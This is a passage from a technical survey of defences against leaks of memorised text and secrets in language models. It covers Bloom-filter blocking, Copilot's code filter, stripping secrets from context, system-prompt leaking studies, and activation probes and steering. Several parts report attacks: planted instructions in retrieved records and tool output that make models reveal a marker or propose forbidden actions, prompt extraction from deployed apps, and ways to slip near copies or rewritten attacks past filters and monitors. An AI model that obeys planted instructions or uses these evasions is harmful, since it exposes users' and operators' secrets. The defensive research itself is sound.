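The software first finds every sequence of ten consecutive tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training text, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. It stores these sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed but random-looking number, convert each sequence into positions in the row, and the software sets the bits there to 1.

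For each token of a reply, the software takes the model's most likely candidate, joins it to the nine tokens before it, and looks up the resulting sequence. If any of the sequence's bits is 0, the sequence is not on the list and the software accepts the token. If all the bits are 1, the software sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely one. Unlike an outright ban on a token, MemFree blocks the token only where it would complete a listed sequence of ten.

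A Bloom filter never misses a sequence on its list, but it sometimes reports one that is not there, because other sequences happen to have set the same bits. Suppose the row has m bits and the software has added N sequences using k hash functions. The chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kN/m). A false positive requires all k bits to be 1, so its probability is about

p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

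With 10 bits per sequence and 7 hash functions, kN/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is 0.4966, so the false-positive rate is 0.5034^7, or about 0.82%. Seven is the best whole number of hash functions for this size because the optimum is (m/N) × ln 2 = 6.93.

Ippolito and colleagues used seven hash functions and accepted a false-positive rate of about 1%. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, for a training collection of about 800 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took 49.8 milliseconds on one processor core, or about 5 microseconds each, so the delay is negligible.

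A false positive also does less harm here than in a filter that refuses requests, because it only replaces one token with another. At a false-positive rate of 0.82% per lookup, about a third of 50-token replies would contain at least one needless replacement.

MemFree prevented almost all exact copying. Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the openings of 30,000 passages from its training data. The model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not on MemFree's blocklist.

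How much legitimate text the filter would block depended on the kind of text. Ippolito and colleagues measured how many reference answers in standard language tasks contained a blocked sequence. The share was 88.6% for summaries of US legislation, partly because the full name of a statute can run to ten tokens, and 99.6% for a Russian task. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into more tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few common words. An operator could reduce wrongful blocking by requiring longer matches or by leaving public documents such as laws off the blocklist.

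### Why near copies remain

If MemFree forces the model to change one token while reproducing a memorised passage, each of the next nine lookups includes the changed token, so the sequences probably don't match anything on the list. The model can then reproduce the next nine tokens unaltered. A tenth would complete a sequence on the list, so the filter forces another change. A copy with nine of every ten tokens intact can therefore pass every check.

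Ippolito and colleagues found such copies in their results, many of which were lists of numbers. This is a serious weakness for personal data, since a list of phone numbers with an occasional wrong digit still discloses most of the numbers. MemFree would block a short secret such as "AX-7741", which is about four tokens long, only if the tokens around it also matched the training text.

One remedy is to also block text that is similar to the original. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared short word sequences, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. In the worst case, counting near copies doubled the amount of memorised text found in unfiltered output. They warn against using the same threshold as a filter, because it could produce many false positives by flagging text that people might not regard as copied.

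### How GitHub Copilot's filter works now

GitHub offers this kind of filter to users of its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), developers have been able since June 2022 to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter that year and found that small stylistic changes to a prompt could get memorised code past it. Near copies also got through when nobody was trying to evade the filter, because the model changed capitals, made small errors or altered the spacing. The researchers had not expected changes in spacing to work, since GitHub said the filter ignored them.

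Copilot's filter still compares text literally. According to GitHub's *Code referencing*, it checks a suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere, so the filter does not protect a company whose private code leaked into a model by a route other than a public GitHub repository.

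Copilot's handling of matches has changed more. Customers can still block matching suggestions, in which case GitHub says Copilot cuts the response short or discards it. If they allow matches instead, GitHub says they can receive a notice that names the repositories and any licences detected. Some newer products offer only the notice. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent, which writes code without supervision, does not support blocking. Even if a customer has blocked matches, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log with a link to the original.

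This makes the system easier to audit, since a Bloom filter can report a match but cannot show where the text came from. It also suits the problem that Copilot's filter addresses, because the code is already public and a developer who knows its source can follow the licence or delete the code. A notice after the fact would not undo the disclosure of a password.

### Keeping the secret out of the model's context

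All of these filters act after the model has received or learned the protected text. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested removing that text beforehand, using a simulated assistant that serves several client companies. A user asked about one client's document, but the context (all the text given to the model) also included another client's record, which contained a secret marker and an instruction to reveal it.

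They ran eight such cases on each of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

| Defence | Runs that leaked the marker, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Labels marking the retrieved text as data | 9 |
| Pattern filter on the retrieved text | 2 |
| Removal of the other client's protected data | 0 |

With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 9 could be chance. The zero would also be weak evidence by itself, because a defence that leaks one time in six would show no leak in 16 runs about 5% of the time. However, there is a reason to expect this zero that doesn't apply to the output filter's. If the software has removed every copy of a secret, the model can print it only by guessing it, and a random code with two letters and four digits, such as "AX-7741", has 6.76 million possible values.

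The same argument covers disguised disclosures. Alpay and Alpay counted only exact markers and did not use an adaptive attacker, but a model that never received the code can't spell it out or encode it, however capable the model or the attacker is. Removal did not measurably reduce usefulness. The models scored 0.361 on harmless requests both with and without removal, though the measure only checks whether the expected words appear.

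The difficult part is then the software that decides what the model may see. In a clinic, a mistake in its access rules would put the wrong patient's record into the model's context.

Removing a secret also does not stop a model from misusing a service that holds it. In another test by Alpay and Alpay, a tool returned text with instructions to take a forbidden action. The undefended models proposed the action in 15 of 16 runs, but never proposed it when the software deleted the action's name from the tool's text. Alpay and Alpay add that a real system should also check each action before carrying it out. If the shop from the earlier example moves "AX-7741" into a separate refund service, no customer can extract it from the bot, but a customer might still persuade the bot to request an improper refund, so the refund service has to check each request.

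### What leaks from deployed applications

Many developers leave confidential material in the system prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms.

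Where possible, the researchers asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two reviewers agreed. This is weaker evidence because a model might repeatedly invent similar instructions, but such inventions are unlikely to account for most of so many leaks.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt, so such instructions often fail. This figure doesn't measure how much they help, because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

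Only 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17, exposed access secrets such as keys for outside services. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key for a mapping service. Another 2.9% revealed developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and 4.7% revealed material from private documents. The applications could have worked without keys or home addresses in their prompts.

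Every leaked prompt, however, contained the application's working instructions. The model needs these instructions in its context and can reveal them in a paraphrase that a string filter would miss. PromptKeeper, a more sophisticated output check, tests statistically whether a reply draws on the hidden prompt. If it seems to, the system generates a new reply from a dummy prompt. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, PromptKeeper held exact recovery to 1% or less.

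Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper against a wider range of attacks, using a language model to rate leakage from 1 to 10. PromptKeeper scored about 2.6 on Llama-2 7B and 2.5 on Mistral 7B, but 5.9 on Llama 3.1 8B, which was no better than some defences that only add text to the system prompt. Replies to harmless requests were also worse, scoring between 4.0 and 5.6 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the defences that only add text. PromptKeeper relies on harmless replies being statistically similar, but replies to open-ended requests varied too much, so it flagged many that had leaked nothing.

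## Experiments on detectors that read activations

A detector that reads activations might detect "AX-7741" even when a reply contains the code in a form that a string filter would miss. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on harmful requests, and only recently on private data and passwords.

### How a probe reaches a decision

The simplest detector of this kind, a linear probe, takes the state h for one token at one layer and computes

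p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe has one weight in w for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid turns it into a score p between 0 and 1. Suppose h contains only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and b is −1. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so p is 0.62.

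To train the probe, a developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and saves the states. Training then adjusts w and b to lower the loss, which is −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Each step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. If the state above came from a harmful text and the multiple is 0.5, the weights become 1.38 and 0.31, b becomes −0.81, and the same state now scores 0.84. The protected model's weights do not change.

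This gives one score per token, but the operator needs one decision per prompt or reply. Imagine two prompts of 1,000 tokens in which ordinary tokens have a total of −4 before the sigmoid. One prompt contains a harmful passage of ten tokens at +4. The other is harmless but has a single misleading token at +4. Three common rules give these scores:

| Rule for combining tokens | Prompt with harmful passage | Harmless prompt |
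|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest single token | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest mean of ten consecutive tokens | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Averaging the token scores dilutes the harmful passage's score with those of the other 990 tokens, while taking the maximum allows one odd word to determine the result. A probe that weights all the tokens can also put too much weight on one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

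### An early comparison with text classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues reported the 43% catch rate in June 2025, in a direct comparison of probes with text classifiers. Their probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, including medical notes and mental-health discussions. The text classifiers were language models that were either prompted or trained on the same GPT-4o conversations.

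The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probes averaged above 0.91, about the same as classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best text classifier caught 55% of the high-stakes conversations, 12 percentage points more than the best probe.

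Training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used improved its AUROC, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted classifier. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text classifiers the same extra examples, so this shows that a probe can adapt with few examples but not that it adapts better than a text classifier.

### How long prompts broke Google's probes

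In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which contained a request among large amounts of program code. The table compares the probes' results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the text.

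| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe within ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

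An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. If s_j is the score of token j and a_j is its learned importance, a simple version computes

score = Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j).

This works well on short prompts but still averages over the whole text. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an importance of 5 and a million ordinary tokens have an importance of 0. Each harmful token counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one, yet the ten together have only 0.15% of the total weight.

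The fix was to compute the weighted average within each run of ten tokens and take the highest result. A longer prompt then no longer dilutes a harmful passage, though it still creates more chances for a false alarm. Training on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources.

Other changes to the input still caused missed attacks. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. On a set of older, publicly known attacks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

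Kramár and colleagues ranked the detectors by combining all these errors into one figure, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses. By this measure, one of their probes had an error of 2.50% and Flash had 2.04%, which contradicts their statement that this probe outperformed every language model they tested. The windowed probe they selected for further tests had an error of 2.64%. These results support their more modest claim that the probes came close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

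A cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed only about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. The experiments covered only prompts, so they provide no evidence about stopping a reply partway.

### Finding the harmful part of a long session

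In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the model developer Reflection AI tested a probe on requests and replies together. They studied sessions in which a model works as an agent, running commands as well as writing text. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory at every token, so each score depends on earlier text as well as the model's current activations.

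The researchers divided the sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks. They trained the probe on more than a million chunks. The test set had 6,282 sessions with 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. Three general-purpose language models served as text classifiers, following the same written policy. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

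| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The gap highlighted in the abstract, 93.1% versus 72.7%, is partly due to the probe flagging more harmless chunks. A fairer comparison comes from a stricter setting, where the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash each flagged 1.6% of harmless chunks. At that setting, the probe caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks and GLM caught 36.8%. The probe is clearly better at locating harm, which matters to an operator who wants to stop one action and let the rest of the session continue. Other operators only need to know which sessions to review, and on that task the probe led Kimi K3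 by 1.5 percentage points at the 5% setting.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's lead over the text classifiers comes from reading activations. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled under the same policy as the test set, while the text classifiers had only a written prompt and one call per chunk. The study did not include a text classifier trained on the same examples, which would have separated the effect of training from the effect of reading activations.

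The probe's advantage also shrank on other material. Alfano and colleagues tested both detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests outside long sessions, keeping the 5% thresholds. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised a false alarm in 18 and Kimi K3 in one, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole while the probe checked every token.

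In another test, the researchers replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. Those attacks had succeeded in 8.27% of attempts, and the probe failed to flag only 0.56%. However, the attacker had worked against Beam without the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to the probe. Even so, 16 of the 88 harmful tasks had at least one success that the probe missed.

The speed tests used a working server with four graphics processors (GPUs) and up to 64 simultaneous users. The server sent each token to the user only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, total output at 64 users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, output fell by 0.6%, which is the figure in the abstract. But adding the fifth GPU reduces output per GPU by about 20%, so sharing is cheaper if users can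 tolerate the extra tenth of a second.

### Private data over long conversations

Unlike the Google and Reflection AI studies, *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) concerns the disclosure of secrets. The assistant in the study holds someone's personal data and talks to people who are allowed to see only some of it. For example, an insurance agent may need the policy details but not what the customer told a doctor.

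For single messages, NeuroFilter is an ordinary linear probe on the last token of the prompt. For conversations, it looks at how the state changes from one message to the next. Let a_t be the state after message t, and let w be weights that the probe learned from such changes. The score is

C_t = w·(a_1 − a_0) + w·(a_2 − a_1) + … + w·(a_t − a_(t−1)).

Das and Fioretto call this score "cumulative activation drift", but the intermediate states cancel in the sum, leaving w·(a_t − a_0). The score therefore depends only on the starting and current activations. If a user steers the conversation towards private data and then away again, the score rises and then falls, so the detector must raise the alarm while the score is high. The method can still recognise a gradual approach, because the model computes a_t from the whole conversation so far.

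In the insurance test, NeuroFilter caught every attack, usually within three messages, and wrongly flagged few or no harmless conversations. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, missed 65% of the attacks. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the test was small. The researchers had 80 conversations of 20 messages each and used half for testing. Even if all 40 had been attacks, a detector that misses 7% of attacks on average would have caught them all about 5% of the time. Llama Guard was also evidently unsuited to the task. It flagged every harmless conversation, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. A text classifier trained on insurance conversations might have done much better.

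A larger test used 900 conversations about many kinds of harm, in which no single message looked harmful. Across six models, NeuroFilter's accuracy passed 80% after three messages and peaked above 90%. This is a good result for such a simple detector, but well below its perfect score in the insurance test.

The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on general harmfulness never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. The probes learned almost unrelated directions for insurance and appointment scheduling, with an average cosine similarity of 0 (identical directions score 1). An operator therefore needs new examples for each kind of disclosure. Most probes lost accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model, so an operator would have to retrain them after an update, which takes little effort once the examples exist.

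NeuroFilter added 0.063 milliseconds per message, compared with 379 for Llama Guard and 2,820 for a set of filters built from larger language models. The assistant took about six seconds to answer, so Llama Guard lengthened the wait by about 6%. NeuroFilter was slower at blocking messages, taking 632 milliseconds compared with Llama Guard's 549. The 32-billion-parameter assistant has to process a message before NeuroFilter can read its activations, whereas the smaller Llama Guard can reject the message before the assistant starts.

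### Requests for passwords and keys

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, the study closest to the shop's problem, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) looked for attempts to extract passwords and keys from a model's context. The models process text from left to right, so their states at the secret "AX-7741" in the system prompt are the same whatever the customer asks later. The detector therefore has to read the states at the end of the customer's message, where the model can combine the request with the secret.

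The detector measures how far the model's activations are from those that harmless prompts produce, at each layer in the last quarter of the model. A small neural network then combines these distances into one score. On Qwen-2.5 7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Matching substrings in the reply gave an AUROC of 0.73, and the best text method, which compared meanings, reached 0.90 with a false-positive rate of 9%. The detector also worked when requests asked for the secret in encoded forms that were absent from its training data.

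The comparison may be unfair to the text methods because they read the replies, while the activation detector classified the request in the prompt. If the model refused some of the requests, its replies contained no secret for a text method to find. The 0.998 also comes from a controlled test in which the researchers knew where the secrets were. On a broader mixture of public attack prompts, the detector caught 88% at the same false-positive rate and added 1 millisecond, compared with 55% and 50 milliseconds for an output filter.

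Chauhan and Revankar also tested slow leaks, in which each reply gives away a little of the secret. They used 50 conversations they had made themselves and did not use the activation detector. Instead, a separate program estimated how many bits of information each reply revealed and blocked the conversation when the total reached ten. It stopped 45 of the 50 conversations, on average at the ninth message, and blocked no harmless ones. Llama Guard, which judged one message at a time, caught six.

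A ten-bit limit is high for a short code. A code like "AX-7741" has 6.76 million possible values, or about 22.7 bits, so a ten-bit leak would leave about 6,600 possibilities. Software could try these quickly if nothing limited the number of guesses. Chauhan and Revankar also warn that their estimate can fall below the true leak. In the conversations they missed, the attack came early and ended before the total reached the limit.

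The activation detectors in both this study and NeuroFilter identify what a user is trying to obtain, not whether a reply contains the secret. Neither study therefore shows how well a probe would detect a disclosure that nobody asked for.

### Running a probe on live traffic

A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text depends on the supplier to add a probe. If the company runs the model itself, it still needs software that can collect the model's activations while serving customers.

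In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes an open-source program for this purpose that works with vLLM, a widely used system for serving models. vLLM saves time by processing many customers' requests together. In one step it might handle six rows of numbers, four from customer A's prompt, one from B's reply and one from C's. By the next step, B's reply may have finished and another customer's request may have taken its place. The program therefore has to work out at every step which row belongs to which customer, because a mistake could stop C's reply over something B wrote.

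Experimenters can also easily collect the wrong activations. For Llama-type models, vLLM passes the state between layers in two parts that the program has to add together. A probe that receives only the first part will still produce a score, but from numbers unlike those it was trained on. Khatri guards against this by running the same small model in a second system and checking that the states match to within 0.1%.

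The operator then has to choose whether the model waits for the probe. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe runs in the background without slowing the reply, but it can only report what it found. If an inline probe takes too long, the operator has to have the software either continue the reply, which risks a disclosure, or end it, which risks cutting off a harmless answer. In vLLM, waiting for one customer's probe delays every request in the same batch.

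Even an inline probe in vLLM stops the reply at least one token late, because vLLM schedules each step before it checks for cancelled requests. The extra token matters most for short secrets such as "AX-7741". Alfano and colleagues' test server avoids the problem by holding each token until its score arrives, and their delay figures include that wait.

Asynchronous probes can leave gaps in the record. Khatri tested a probe that was deliberately about half as fast as the model. When the software discarded states the probe had no time to read, about half of the 1,008 states were lost. When the software kept them all, the model's output rate fell by 53%. An operator who wants a complete log therefore needs a probe that can keep up with the model, or has to accept slower replies.

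Faster probes added little delay. When Khatri ran the 2019 model GPT-2 on a laptop, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. Khatri gives no figures for GPUs, where the model itself runs much faster, so Alfano and colleagues' measurements are a better guide for a commercial service.

### Why a high score need not make a useful alarm

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an operator has to pick one threshold and accept its errors. Suppose that out of 100 harmless cases, five score above every harmful case and the other 95 score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 5% catches no harmful cases.

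In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that a probe can rank cases well but fail to catch them at a fixed threshold. The probe had to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in the data it read. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. Two other detectors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%. The test was small, and Gao had planned for at least 40 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, but two missing cases can't explain why a probe with such a high AUROC caught none.

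Probes did better when Gao tested them again on McKenzie and colleagues' data. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, a detector based on words caught 38% of the high-stakes conversations, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. The combination's actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. So activations can add useful information to a text detector, at least when that detector is simple.

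Agents are difficult partly because one task gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If a harmless task involves ten checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Gao's agent made ten attempts at each task, and a false alarm in any attempt counted against the detector. False alarms accumulate in the same way when an operator's software checks every message in a conversation, so the operator has to set the threshold using whole conversations.

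Setting that threshold takes many harmless examples. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless conversations. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the operator needs 59 conversations, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A limit of 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. One of Gao's four data sets had only 23 harmless cases for this purpose, so Gao set no threshold for it.

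The calculation also assumes that future traffic resembles those conversations. The rate at which Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged harmless sessions varied widely with their source. With one set of thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of the harmless coding sessions, 2.5% of those from their own simulations, 6.9% of those from real use, and about 19% of those supplied by a red-teaming company. The last figure has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

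## Experiments on suppressing content by changing activations

Activation suppression alters the model's computation directly, so unlike a probe, it doesn't need other software to stop the reply in time. Researchers have used it to try to stop models from disclosing memorised email addresses, private data in prompts and whole system prompts. Disclosure usually fell, but in several experiments the edit also had unintended effects.

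### Subtracting a direction and removing it

The simplest methods need a direction v in activation space that is linked to the content. Researchers usually find it by running the model on texts with and without the content, averaging the states in each group, and taking the difference:

v = mean(h with content) − mean(h without content).

They then scale v to length 1. Steering subtracts a fixed multiple of this vector from the state at a chosen layer:

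h′ = h − αv.

The operator chooses the strength α. Projection instead removes however much of v the state contains:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1). Then h·v is 4, and projection leaves (3, 0). Steering with α = 2 leaves (3, 2), which weakens the trace of the content but doesn't remove it. If harmless text produces the state (3, 0), which has no component along v, projection doesn't change it, but steering moves it to (3, −2).

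Collateral damage arises because directions overlap. If the model uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for something unrelated, such as tracking order numbers, the reading along that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 before the projection and 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 after it. Later layers therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the signal for order numbers. A real state has thousands of numbers, so it has more room for separate directions, but the model also has to fit many concepts into it.

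### Limiting the change to suspicious states

An operator can reduce this damage by editing the state only when some score s(h) exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h − αv if s(h) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise.

The score can come from a probe. Harmless text then suffers only when the probe is wrong.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the threshold with a calculation that makes the edit shrink to nothing on harmless prompts. It uses

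h′ = h + λΔPh,

where λ sets the strength. The matrix P turns the activations of a sample of harmless prompts into approximately zero, and the learned matrix Δ turns whatever is left into a push towards refusal. If harmless prompts used only the first of two numbers, P would keep only the second. A harmless state of (3, 0) would become (0, 0), giving no edit, while (3, 4) would become (0, 4) and give a strong one. Harmless prompts to a real model are more varied than this, so the protection depends on how well the sample represents the operator's traffic.

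Clamping works on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. The encoder turns the state h into a long list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder D rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Clamping sets selected features to fixed values, usually zero, before the decoder runs. Because the rebuilt state is never exact, the standard formula, as Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, give it, adds the error back:

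h′ = D(clamp(z)) + (h − ĥ).

A typical decoder multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Clamping feature f to zero therefore subtracts z_f d_f, its activity times its direction, from the state. With an activity of 4 and a direction of (0, 1), clamping turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), as projection did. But clamping to zero changes the state only when the feature is active, because otherwise z_f is already zero.

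An earlier method put the change into the model's weights. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced "circuit breakers", which use a kind of training called representation rerouting. For harmful text, the training penalises any remaining similarity between the new activations and the original ones:

loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)).

For harmless text, rerouting penalises the squared distance between h_old and h_new to keep those activations where they were. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) based its detector's training on the two rerouting losses, but warned that rerouting can affect harmless inputs too. Steering, projection and clamping leave the weights unchanged, so an operator can adjust the strength of the edit or switch it off without retraining.

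### Memorised email addresses

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test on personal data. They fine-tuned two open models, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b, on the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence. They then asked for the addresses of 3,300 people, wording each request four ways, for a total of 13,200 prompts. Gemma revealed the correct address in response to 5.15% of the prompts, or about 680 times.

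To choose a layer, the researchers trained a probe at each one to distinguish texts with email addresses from texts without them. The probe at layer 9 did best, at 94.7%, though those at several other layers came within half a percentage point. At layer 9 they trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features, up to 512 of which could be active at once. They either set the features most active on email addresses to zero or steered within the list of features, editing only the latest token at each step of the reply. For comparison, they made similar edits directly to the model's activations.

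The table gives some of the results for Gemma. Accuracy is the average over three sets of questions on science and everyday knowledge.

| Edit | Leaks, with autoencoder | Accuracy, with autoencoder | Leaks, without | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| 2,000 features or activations set to zero | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steering along a probe's direction, selected features only | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
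| Steering along the difference of averages | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

The results for Llama were similar. Its leak rate was 2.92%, and setting 2,000 features to zero eliminated the leaks but lowered accuracy from 65.77% to 64.60%. Steering along a probe's direction also eliminated the leaks and lowered accuracy less, to 65.29%.

These are large reductions with little loss of accuracy. The evidence is mixed for Frikha and colleagues' other conclusion, that editing an autoencoder's features works better than editing the raw activations. The autoencoder's biggest advantage is in the row for setting 2,000 values to zero. But a state in Gemma2-2b has only 2,304 numbers, so the edit without the autoencoder erased 87% of the state, while the edit with it erased 3% of the available features. In the next row, the autoencoder's advantage is 0.12 percentage points of accuracy and about four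 leaks. In the last row, the autoencoder made accuracy worse.

The accuracy tests also leave out the most likely kind of damage. The researchers learned their directions from texts with and without email addresses, a comparison that doesn't separate private addresses from public ones. A shop's bot with the same edit might be unable to give customers the shop's own contact address, and questions about science would not reveal this problem.

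### Whether the edit hit its target

Leaks may have fallen because the edit disabled the part of the computation that retrieves the address, or because it disturbed the state so much that the model could no longer reproduce any precise string. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026), a reply to *PrivacyScalpel*, tries to distinguish between these explanations.

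They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes, each of which ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. With three layers per model and four kinds of data, this gave 36 cases. In each case they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data, and then tested it on 50 other patients and nine text formats. The edit was

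h′ = h − 2z_f d_f,

which subtracts twice as much as setting the feature to zero would.

A common measure of success is log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. Lee and colleagues counted an average fall of at least 0.3 as apparent success, and 17 of the 36 cases passed. But a fall of 0.3 multiplies the probability by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. A digit with a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.67 and remain the most likely choice, so the model would still usually print it.

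They therefore also measured how far the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking of candidates, by summing log₂(rank) over the tokens of the name or number. A token contributes 0 if it is ranked first and 1 if it is ranked second. An edit had to raise the total by at least 1 to pass.

To control for the size of the edit, a second edit moves the state equally far in a random direction. If the chosen feature has an activity of 5 and a direction of length 1, both edits move the state by 10. Suppose the chosen edit lowers the log-probability by 2. If the random edit also lowers it by about 2, the size of the disturbance explains the result, but if the random edit lowers it by only 0.01, the direction must matter. Lee and colleagues required the chosen feature to have at least five times the effect of the control on both measures.

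Of the 36 cases, only the suppression of names at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B met all the requirements. There, the chosen feature changed the log-probability about 2,000 times as much as the random direction did. Lowering the required ratio from five to two allowed only two more cases to pass. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the random direction had a larger effect than the chosen feature for all four kinds of data.

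A random direction may be a poor comparison because the model may never use anything like it, so the researchers also used the directions of other features from the same autoencoder as controls. For names at layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had a much stronger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 other features had an even stronger one. In the one successful case, all 20 other features had a much weaker effect than the chosen one.

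They also checked that the result did not come from using log-probability both to choose features and to judge them. In a separate experiment, they chose features by how often each was active just before the personal data. Of 150 such features, 146 had between half and twice the effect of a random direction.

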